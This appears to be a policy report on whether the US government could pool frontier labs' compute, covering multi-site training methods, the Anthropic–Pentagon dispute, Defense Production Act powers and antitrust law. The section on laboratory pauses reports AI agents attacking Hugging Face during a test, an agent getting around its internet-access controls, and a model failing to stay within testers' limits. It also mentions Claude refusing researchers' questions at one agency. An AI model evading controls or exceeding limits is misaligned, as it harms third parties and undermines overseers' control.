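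In the trillion-parameter example, exchanging once every 100 steps cuts the average load on the link a hundredfold. The sites would compute for 500 seconds and then exchange for 160 seconds over the 100-gigabit link. Their chips would be working 76% of the time, the same share as if the sites exchanged at every step over a link a hundred times faster.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) removes most of the remaining wait by sending the model in pieces while training continues. Sending a hundredth of the model takes 1.6 seconds, so it can finish within a five-second training step.

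The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient, and this efficiency loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which took the figure from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Eight equal sites would then do the work of a little over five. If the efficiency loss kept growing at the same rate, a run on 10,000 small sites would need six times as much compute as a single-site run.

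Pooling a few large clusters would lose less efficiency than pooling many small ones. Suppose five companies each lent the government a block of 20,000 Blackwell chips. One block would take about ten months to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. Five blocks in one place would take two months, and five separate blocks would take a little under three if the loss follows Epoch AI's pattern.

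### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

In both versions of DiLoCo, a slow or broken site still delays the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, avoids this. Each site trains continuously and sends pieces of its model to a central synchronizer. The synchronizer waits briefly, merges whatever has arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends the result back. If a site breaks down, the others keep training, and the failed site copies the current model when it returns.

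| Run | Parameters | Where it trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 groups of GPUs, over the internet | About 7 minutes of exchange for every 38 minutes of training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, eight-group test (2026) | 5 billion | Eight separate groups of Google chips | 69.8% on text tests, against 70.1% for ordinary training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, long-distance test (2026) | 12 billion | Four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second | More than 20 times faster than conventional methods of exchange |
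| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Groups of at least eight GPUs, over the internet | 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's older Llama 2 70B |

The 0.3-point gap in the eight-group test is too small to mean much. Google got similar results at 9 billion parameters and with small mixture-of-experts models. The team says the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. If that continued, Epoch AI's estimate of the penalty would be too high for a frontier model.

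*Decoupled DiLoCo*, a Google blog post (Douillard, 2026), compares 88% useful working time for the new method with 27% for conventional training when chips fail often. The team's technical paper gives a fairer comparison, showing that conventional training reaches 58% if it can continue with fewer chips after a failure. The figures come from a simulation of 1.2 million chips, whereas the team used thousands of physical chips.

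Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they call the largest collaborative training run over the internet. Anyone with suitable GPUs could join or leave. Each participant trained for 30 steps and then sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, rounded to two bits each, which made each message more than 146 times smaller. It kept the rest to add to its next update.

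The resulting model beat Llama 2 70B on general knowledge but trailed it on common-sense tests, scoring 80.6% against 84.3% on one called HellaSwag. Llama 2 had trained on almost twice as much text, and the two models used different data, so the comparison can't show how much training over the internet hurt performance. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest achievement for a model finished in 2026.

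By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what Grok 4 took. Epoch AI found that internet training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but it doesn't expect internet runs to catch up this decade. It thinks organisers will find it harder to get enough chips than to work around slow links. A pool of frontier laboratories would have plenty of chips. But nobody has publicly shown that infrequent exchange between sites works for a model with trillions of parameters, and a government would take a large risk by trying it for the first time in a crisis.

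### Work that needs no fast links between sites

A user's question to a chatbot can go to any data center that holds a copy of the model. The answer takes far longer to compute than to send around the world. Epoch AI points out that even if the data center were on the Moon, computing the answer might take longer than the trip. A government that wanted 100,000 copies of a model to search for software flaws could run 20,000 at each of five sites.

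Small experiments are just as easy to distribute across sites. An engineer who wants to test 50 ways of cleaning training data can run 25 tests in one building and 25 in another, then compare the scores. Each site can also generate its own batch of artificial training data, such as practice problems, and send back the text. But each experiment still has to fit on one site. A trial run on 5,000 chips needs all of them close together, so five campuses are much more useful than a thousand server rooms with 50 chips each.

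Much of reinforcement learning also works over slow links. Developers use this kind of training to teach models to reason. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the trainer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Most of the computing goes into generating the answers, and the sites that do this need only an occasional copy of the weights, which can be a few versions old. Sending new weights for a trillion-parameter model once an hour would occupy a 100-gigabit-per-second link for less than 5% of the time.

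Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model called INTELLECT-2 on answers generated by more than 800 separate machines or groups of machines. Generating the answers used four times as much compute as adjusting the model's weights. The company ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting, so even a company that specialises in dispersed training sometimes prefers one site.

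*TensorHub* (2026) tested the same division of work between two ordinary data centers, where one adjusted the model's weights and the other generated answers. When every group of GPUs in the second data center fetched the new weights over the slow link, each GPU waited 7.8 seconds. When one group fetched the weights and passed them on within the data center, only that group's two GPUs had to wait for the link, and their wait was 2.5 seconds.

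### How much of a laboratory's compute needs one site

OpenAI's 2024 spending gives the clearest split. The table sets Denain and Wu's estimates for research beside Epoch AI's figure for inference.

| Use of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Approximate spending | Share | Does it need fast links between sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% | Yes, if one site is too small |
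| Experiments, data generation and unreleased models | $4.5 billion | 66% | Mostly no |
| Inference for customers | $1.8 billion | 27% | No |

The inference figure leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* calls it debatable whether to count that as OpenAI's compute. Counting it would make the share that needs fast links even smaller.

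The split has changed since 2024, but neither OpenAI's roughly even division in 2025 nor Anthropic's accounts for 2026 show how much went to final runs. AI developers also do more reinforcement learning now and often count it as part of the final run, so a growing share of "training" is work that separate sites can do.

These shares of spending don't measure how important each job is. The experiments are worth running partly because they lead to a large final run. A pool that could do everything except that run would still need someone with a large enough cluster to finish the work.

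### Different chips, closed networks and shared machines

Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use different low-level software. An engineer can't simply move a training program from one to another, because the code that divides the model among the chips and carries data between them has to suit the hardware. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon and Google, and Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, so a laboratory can work with several kinds. But running Claude for customers on one kind and research on another is much easier than splitting a single training run between them.

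Exchanging updates infrequently makes it easier to mix kinds of chip, since each site can use its own software for the ordinary training steps. The sites mainly need to agree on the model's design and the format of the updates. The Google team trained a small model on two kinds of TPU at once, with the slowest groups running 18% behind the fastest. The model scored about as well as one trained with every group waiting for the slowest. Without the synchronizer's short wait, the average score on image tests fell from 37.0% to 25.7%.

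That experiment used one company's chips and software. Meta's Prometheus also mixes generations, but mainly of Nvidia chips. Combining Nvidia's chips with Google's in one frontier run would be a harder test, because small differences in how the two kinds round numbers could make the sites' copies of the model diverge faster.

A joint run limited to Nvidia chips would be much smaller than one that used all five frontier laboratories' compute. OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which rely mainly on Nvidia, had about 3.3 million H100-equivalents between them at the end of 2025. That is about twice what OpenAI had alone, while all five laboratories together had 3.6 times as much as OpenAI.

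Separate companies face other technical barriers. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) describes institutions whose GPUs sit behind firewalls and "incompatible software stacks that no single operator controls". Rivals have good reason to keep their firewalls. Covenant-72B avoided part of this problem by having participants upload their updates to online storage, so their machines never had to connect directly. A program then tested whether each update improved the model and rejected bad ones. Rival laboratories could use a similar check, but each would still have a full copy of the shared model.

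Epoch AI describes another approach, in which Pluralis Research split an 8-billion-parameter model among the participants, so no machine had to store all of it. That might suit companies that don't trust each other with the weights, though frontier models are far larger.

Classified networks have no link to commercial ones, so chips inside them could not exchange training updates with an outside data center every few minutes. Staff could still bring in a finished model and train it further on secret data. Taking the new weights out would be difficult, because a model can reveal parts of its training data. To train one model across several sites on secret data, the government would have to approve every site and protect the fibre between them. If the run used no secret data, the government could do it on commercial machines and bring the finished model in afterwards.

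A long training run on the national laboratories' shared supercomputers would keep other projects waiting. Decoupled DiLoCo might let a laboratory lend only the chips that are idle at night. Google simulated a day-night cycle in which a run began with four groups of chips and at times had twelve more. The run finished in 62% of the time it would have taken with four groups throughout, and the model scored about the same. The conventional method, given the same extra chips, took 80% of the time. A laboratory would have to trust the outside run enough to let it onto the machine, but its own scientists could have the chips back each morning.

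### Which gains a pool could get without one site

A merged project could serve more users, run more experiments and generate more training data from the first day without linking any of its sites. A pool of separate companies could do the same if they agreed on which jobs to run. These three kinds of work made up more than 90% of the compute in OpenAI's 2024 figures. Laboratories also don't need fast links to avoid duplicating experiments, since they can email each other their results.

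A larger training run would take more preparation. With dedicated fibre and one kind of chip, several sites could probably match a single campus of the same total size, with a few days' delay. Without the fibre, eight large sites might lose up to a third of their combined compute and would be using a method that nobody has demonstrated at frontier scale. This gap may widen as hardware improves. Researchers from Ohio State University said in November 2026 that chips were gaining speed faster than the links between them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

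A single owner could order every site to install the same software, while separate companies would have to negotiate this. The owner could also build a new campus for the largest runs. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, since any method that works across several sites also works on one. But a utility can take more than four and a half years to process a request for 200 megawatts or more. In the meantime, a merged project would probably give each campus a different job, as China's does in *AI 2027*. Separate companies could divide the work the same way by contract.

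## Whether a contract lets the government direct the laboratories

Companies can divide work by contract as long as each agrees to do its share. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude without conditions. The dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of what the government can do when a laboratory refuses.

### Two limits and a demand for all lawful uses

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic eventually cut 25 pages of restrictions on military use to two conditions, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Hindustan Times. It wanted assurances that nobody would use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

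The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". It also said it did not intend to use the model for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides were therefore mostly arguing about who decides how the model may be used. A commander doesn't want to need a software company's permission in the middle of an operation, while a company that drops its conditions has to trust every future administration's reading of the law.

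In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic comply. On February 27 and March 3, he and President Trump instead designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. The department would have struggled to defend both positions about the same model, because the Defense Production Act is for obtaining things that national defense needs, while a supply chain designation keeps out products that endanger it.

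The ban on contractors was potentially the strongest of these measures. Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon agreement, whose $200 million ceiling was about 2% of what the company spent on compute in the first half of 2026. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon and also supply Anthropic with compute. If they had followed the ban strictly, Anthropic could have lost most of its chips.

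### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The table draws mainly on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
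| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Result | Anthropic won on August 27, 2026 | Anthropic lost 2-1 on September 25, 2026 |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks the broader designation | The department may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, had already provisionally blocked the designation on March 26. In August she called the government's record of its reasons "slim". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she found that the designation did not fit the statute and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

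The other case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 three of its judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk reported that they weighed a limited financial loss for one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. When the same panel heard arguments in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

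The majority's September decision affects other laboratories. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. It had also shown that Anthropic objected that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude once it was installed. The majority still saw enough risk, because Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law requires malicious intent.

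The court in effect accepted that a developer influences its model through training even when it cannot reach the machine that runs it, and this is true of every laboratory. OpenAI cannot remotely switch off its model on the Los Alamos supercomputer Venado, but the model will still refuse whatever its training led it to refuse. A government that buys a finished model also gets the developer's training choices, and to change them it needs the weights and people who know how to retrain the model.

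On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the petition, arguing that no company can promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

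The America First Policy Institute supports the Pentagon, arguing in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

On November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to one, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a prediction. The petition was still pending in late November.

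### What the switch took

On September 10, Emil Michael told reporters that the move to other models was about 90% complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the transition had "been great", but Vincent did not report how much it cost. The visible problems were mostly lost time and confusion.

In mid-July the Air Force told several of the largest defense contractors to remove Anthropic products from software in weapons and control systems by September 1. Hindustan Times reported that they risked losing Pentagon business if they failed. About a month later the Pentagon told them they did not have to remove the products immediately, though that could change again depending on the litigation. Contractors that had begun replacing software had done at least some of the work unnecessarily. After the September ruling, Mondaq advised that contractors need not remove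 anything until a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, has kept using Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to probe American military networks and look for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Agency officials argued that fixing flaws in US military systems would be much harder without it. A recently departed senior official compared giving up Mythos completely to "unilateral disarmament".

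The Pentagon can fairly claim that it got its AI without accepting Anthropic's conditions. Eight other companies agreed in May to provide models, chips or cloud services for "lawful operational use", and the military moved most of its classified work to new suppliers within seven months. An appeals court confirmed that the department can exclude a supplier over how its model might behave.

Anthropic can point out that it never gave up its two limits, and that no official found a way to force it to. It also won in California, and in October it agreed to sell Claude to civilian agencies at a discount. The NSA's testing supports Anthropic's argument that the ban deprived the military of something valuable. But the company lost its place on the military's classified networks.

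The Pentagon's main legal success was a right to stop buying, which doesn't give the government any chips or let it decide what a laboratory trains. Still, the threat of exclusion may make other companies more willing to accept the department's terms, especially those with more military business to lose than Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling could turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into one the government can use against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

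### What a priority-rated order can compel

By contrast, Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts for materials and services and to put defense orders first, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used the Act to give vaccine-related contracts priority.

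Officials use this power by putting a rating on an order. Suppose the Air Force sends a cloud company an order for 20,000 Blackwell GPUs for three months, with the top "DX" rating. Under the Commerce Department's rules, the order would work roughly like this:

1. The company has ten working days to accept or reject it, or less in an emergency.
2. If it accepts, it must move unrated customers aside as far as it needs to in order to deliver on time.
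3. It passes the rating on to its own suppliers, so that a maker of network equipment has to put the order first too.
4. If a displaced customer sues for damages, the Act protects the company.

The Air Force would still have to pay, and at the price Google pays SpaceX, three months would cost about $500 million. That is two and a half times the ceiling of one of the 2025 prototype agreements.

Compute seems to fit this system well, because cloud companies already sell it as a service. A rated order would also reach the laboratories indirectly, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. An order to a company they rent from could take chips away from a training run without any order to the laboratory. But that company, not the government, would normally choose which customers to displace. The cloud companies would keep their data centers, unlike in the transfer that *AI 2027* imagines.

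Access to a model is a harder case. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons are part of those terms. The government could answer that "terms of sale" covers matters like price and delivery, and doesn't let a supplier control how the military uses a product. No court seems to have settled this. Even if the government won, the order would give it priority for the version of Claude that Anthropic sells, which might still refuse some requests.

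A company may also reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. This would probably protect an unreleased model. It might not protect SpaceX's own training chips, because a company that has sold some of a service must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold.

The Act's separate allocation power goes further. Under the Commerce Department's rules, officials can issue a "set-aside", which requires a company to reserve materials, services or facilities for rated orders the government has not yet placed. In principle, they could order every large cloud company to hold back 5% of its GPUs. They could also issue a directive requiring a company to stop using a resource for a particular purpose. The government has rarely used allocations in recent decades, although it did so in 2020 to keep scarce masks and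 gloves from leaving the country. A set-aside would come closer to directing compute than any contract the government has signed with a laboratory, and companies would almost certainly challenge it.

Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. He must also find that the government can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. H100s rent for more in 2026 than they did when new, so he could make a good case that AI chips are scarce.

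None of these powers would produce more chips quickly. In October 2026 Trump used another part of the Act, which offers companies loans and purchase commitments, to spend $150 million on increasing gasoline and diesel production. Tom Kloza, an energy adviser, told CBS News that refiners had no slack and that production "can't be added regardless of political will". Data centers have no slack either when every GPU already has a customer. An order can reassign existing chips within a month, but adding capacity by constructing new data centers takes much longer.

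### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them, and the renewals have been getting shorter. The powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, and in November Congress extended them to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). By August they were due to expire on September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill then extended them to December 11, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, and Trump signed the bill on September 2.

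The law was therefore in force in late November, with about two weeks left before it expired. Congress may well extend it again. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists another stopgap into early 2027 among the likely outcomes, though it also says a partial shutdown is possible.

If the Act lapsed, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. They could arguably keep placing rated orders under umbrella contracts that already had a rating, and companies would keep their protection from damages claims. A government that expected to need GPUs in an emergency would therefore be safer signing a rated umbrella contract with a cloud company in advance, even if it ordered nothing at first.

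A House committee voted 41-0 in April for a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 but narrow its priority power. The president could use that power only after the government had formally declared a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The restriction might have little effect, because presidents often declare national emergencies and leave many in force for years. The bill had no Senate companion as of August.

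### When a laboratory stops its own work

A laboratory can also pause its work without any dispute with the government. OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

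In late September OpenAI went further and paused training for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access. Within days the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits testers set, according to Reuters.

These pauses are supply problems for customers. An agency that had planned its work around GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to use an older model or another company's. The published terms of the Pentagon's agreements don't oblige a laboratory to train a new model by a given date or to hand over one it considers unsafe. A rated order wouldn't help much if the model had never been on sale.

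A merged project would face the same technical problem, and its leaders might also decide to stop, but the government would make that decision and see all the evidence. As a customer, it depends largely on the companies to tell it what went wrong, though the briefings in the 2025 contracts might cover some of this. In a crisis, officials might accept a risk that OpenAI's managers would not, or want a pause that a company was reluctant to make. Contracts that cover only access to finished models give officials little say in either case.

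Using several suppliers reduces the disruption if only one company pauses. It helps much less when two leading laboratories find similar problems within weeks of each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer.

### Relying on SpaceX

SpaceX launches military satellites, runs the Starlink network that American forces use for communications, and supplies Grok to the Pentagon. If the reported talks about data center capacity succeed, it will also provide some of the chips.

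Officials have already seen how quickly SpaceX's position can change. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Trump, Elon Musk said the company would start retiring the Dragon spacecraft that carries astronauts to the International Space Station. He took it back within hours, but The Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon officials urged other space companies to develop alternatives faster.

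Michael's case for having several AI suppliers also applies to compute, but suppliers listed separately can still depend on each other. Google and Reflection AI both signed classified agreements with the Pentagon in May, and both rent chips from SpaceX. Google has a huge number of its own chips, but if SpaceX ended Reflection's lease, the Pentagon could lose progress on one of its open models even if it had no contract dispute itself.

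The Pentagon would also find it much harder to exclude SpaceX than Anthropic. It could replace Claude because OpenAI, Google and xAI had similar models ready. It has no comparable replacement for all of SpaceX's launches and satellites, so a threat to stop buying would hurt the department at least as much as the company. If SpaceX also supplied compute, it would have more bargaining power over the others.

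The Pentagon could limit its dependence on SpaceX by renting from several cloud companies, including Amazon once its planned government data centers open. But SpaceX may still make the cheapest offer, and each purchase could make sense even as the dependence grew.

### Where a customer's leverage runs out

The table compares what the government could get through an ordinary contract with what a rated order might add while the Defense Production Act is in force. The right-hand column is partly a judgment about legal questions that courts have not decided.

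| What the government wants | Ordinary contract | Rated order |
|---|---|---|
| A model already on sale | Yes, on terms both sides accept | Priority over other customers, probably on the usual terms |
| The same model without the developer's limits | Only if the developer agrees | Doubtful |
| GPUs from a cloud company | Yes, if enough are free | Yes, even if other customers have to make room |
| A model the developer is withholding | Only if the developer agrees | Probably not |
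| An end to a laboratory's own training run | Only if the laboratory agrees | Perhaps indirectly, by taking chips it rents |

A customer has the most leverage when several companies sell roughly the same thing and it can wait to switch. Other companies' models were close enough substitutes for Claude, and the department could tolerate the delay partly because it kept using Claude while it installed them. If the government had needed to stop using Claude overnight, it would have lost most of its classified AI.

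The government has much less leverage over a company that has something no competitor can match. The nearest example is Anthropic's Mythos, which the NSA kept testing despite the Pentagon's own ban. The government can make Anthropic an offer or threaten its other business, but neither lets an official instruct its engineers.

If the companies stay separate, the government could exert the most control over their compute. Chips are more interchangeable than models, cloud companies already rent them to outside customers, and a rated order or a set-aside could redirect them within weeks. That may be enough to run existing models or a few thousand experiments. A large joint training run would also need engineers from several laboratories to work on one model, and the Act's priority and allocation powers apply to materials, services and facilities. A company might accept an order for engineering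 services if it already sells them, but the government would struggle to make reluctant researchers do their best work.

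## Whether competing laboratories would share models and methods

In 2026 SpaceX rented huge numbers of GPUs to Anthropic and Google, although its own Grok competes with Claude and Gemini. There is no public sign that any of the three has shown another its weights or training methods. A merged project would combine compute, weights and training methods, and one of its main advantages is that it would run each experiment only once. To get that advantage, separate companies would have to tell each other about methods they now keep secret.

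### Why chips are easier to trade than methods

When a lease on chips ends, the owner gets its machines back. Both companies also know roughly what the chips are worth, because others rent similar ones, but a training method has no market price. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge the value of information until he has it, and by then he has it without paying. Suppose Google found a way to train models with a fifth less compute. OpenAI would want to test the method before paying, but Google would have to explain it first, and OpenAI's engineers would still know it if the company decided not to buy.

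Google would also lose its lead. Amodei called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model "very substantial" because the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). When the gap is that small, one good training technique could be worth more than the rent on a large block of chips.

Methods spread between laboratories, but slowly. Researchers change jobs, and California law generally voids contracts that stop them from joining a competitor. Laboratories also publish some of their work, as Google did with DiLoCo. A government that wanted to end duplicated experiments would need the results while they were new, when they are most valuable to the company that has them.

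Companies will share methods for a high enough price. Under terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models until 2032 and its confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and owned roughly a quarter of it. The two are separate companies that compete for some of the same customers, but the sharing came with a large ownership stake and years of negotiation.

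### Who owns the models, the data and the inventions

The government hasn't paid for that kind of access. Under standard defense contract rules, its rights in software depend mainly on who funded the development. If the government paid for everything, it can generally use and share the software as it likes. If a company built a commercial product with its own money, the government normally gets a licence like any other customer's. The laboratories' other transaction agreements leave ownership open to negotiation. But the Defense Department first committed only about $2 million to each laboratory, far less than its models cost, so the department was in a weak position to ask for ownership.

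In August 2025 the department published guidance advising officials who buy AI systems to try to get the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade a system throughout its life, with or without the original developer, according to Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. The concern goes back to aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22, for which the government had not bought enough technical data and so struggled to change its maintenance plans. To upgrade an AI model, however, the department would need the weights and probably some of the training code, which laboratories guard more closely than anything else they have.

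When engineers adapt a model with government data, they can store the changes as a small separate file that works only with the original model. The department could own that file and still need OpenAI's weights and permission to use it. The government redacted the part of OpenAI's agreement that covers "Mission Models", so outsiders can't tell who keeps the adapted versions.

| Item | Who usually owns it | What the government gets |
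|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's existing model | The laboratory | Use on the terms it negotiates |
| Government data given to a company | The government | Control over further use, if the contract protects it |
| A model adapted with government data | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| An invention made with a Genesis award | Usually the team that made it | A licence to use it |

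The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 sets the rule on Genesis inventions for universities and small companies. The Energy Department can claim title to large companies' inventions but often waives it. The government's licence lets it use an invention without paying again, but gives a rival laboratory no rights. The licence also doesn't cover unpatented know-how, which probably includes most of what makes one laboratory's training better than another's. Partners in a joint project with a national laboratory under a CRADA can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years, by which time the results would have little value to a competitor.

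Data has clearer protection, at least in civilian agencies. White House guidance from April 2025 requires those agencies' contracts to bar companies from training commercial models on private government data without the agency's consent. The guidance doesn't cover national security systems, so the military has to write its own protections.

### Antitrust law

Even laboratories that wanted to cooperate would have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost automatically. They usually judge joint research by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

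A joint training run is easier to defend than a joint pause because it produces something new. But a pool of chips could involve both. If five laboratories each lend a third of their research chips, their own products will improve more slowly, and a plaintiff could describe that as an agreement to hold back.

On September 18, 2026, four consumers filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, and asked for triple damages. They rely almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which the plaintiffs argue shows that the companies knew about the legal risk. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for a waiver, and OpenAI's policy chief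 then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The court hasn't decided whether there was an agreement, but the case will make company lawyers more careful.

The laboratories were already cautious about cooperating before the lawsuit filed in September. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes a request from Anthropic for official guidance on what rivals may do together. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that laboratory employees often blame their lawyers' antitrust concerns for the lack of cooperation. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) increased the uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They asked for comments on possible new guidance by May 21, 2026, according to the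 Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). New guidelines would not protect the companies from private lawsuits like the September one.

Hanley and Rao (2026) dispute that antitrust law is the problem. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because a broad exemption could hide agreements to keep prices up or shut out startups. Even without the Sherman Act, the laboratories would have strong commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret.

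### Legal routes for cooperation

Since 1984, what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act has reduced the antitrust risk of research joint ventures. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC, usually within 90 days of signing their agreement, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of triple. A Just Security article calls this procedure too formal for researchers who need to warn each other about a new threat quickly. The formality matters less for a joint training run, which would need a detailed contract anyway.

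A bill introduced in July 2026 would let companies cooperate faster on security by protecting them when they share information, help each other or coordinate delays to deal with six kinds of risk, including theft by China and AI that people can't shut down. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before any joint delay, and prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. Just Security, whose authors helped shape the bill, supports it. The bill would not protect laboratories that shared methods to build a better model.

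Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could cover much more. It allows competitors to make "voluntary agreements" for national defense, roughly as follows:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defense or preparations for it.
2. Officials consult the attorney general and the head of the FTC, and work out an agreement with the companies.
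3. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose.
4. Companies that keep to the agreement can use it as a defense against antitrust claims. If it causes them to break other contracts during an emergency, they may have a defense there too.

Unlike the power to issue rated orders, section 708 does not expire when Congress fails to renew the Act.

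During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to set up an agreement with companies that made and distributed medical supplies. The agreement, which began in August 2020, let them discuss stocks, shortages and where supplies should go without worrying that this would count as collusion. The first detailed plan, for protective equipment such as masks and gowns, followed in December, nine months after the national emergency began. Later plans covered test kits, medicines, medical devices and gases such as oxygen.

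The COVID-19 agreement mostly coordinated supplies. A similar agreement for compute might let cloud companies decide which of them would free chips in an emergency and how they would share the cost. That would be a natural use of section 708, and officials could draft the agreement in advance to avoid another slow start. An agreement to exchange training methods would be a less natural use, though the law's wording is broad enough that a president could try it. Companies could decline to join either agreement.

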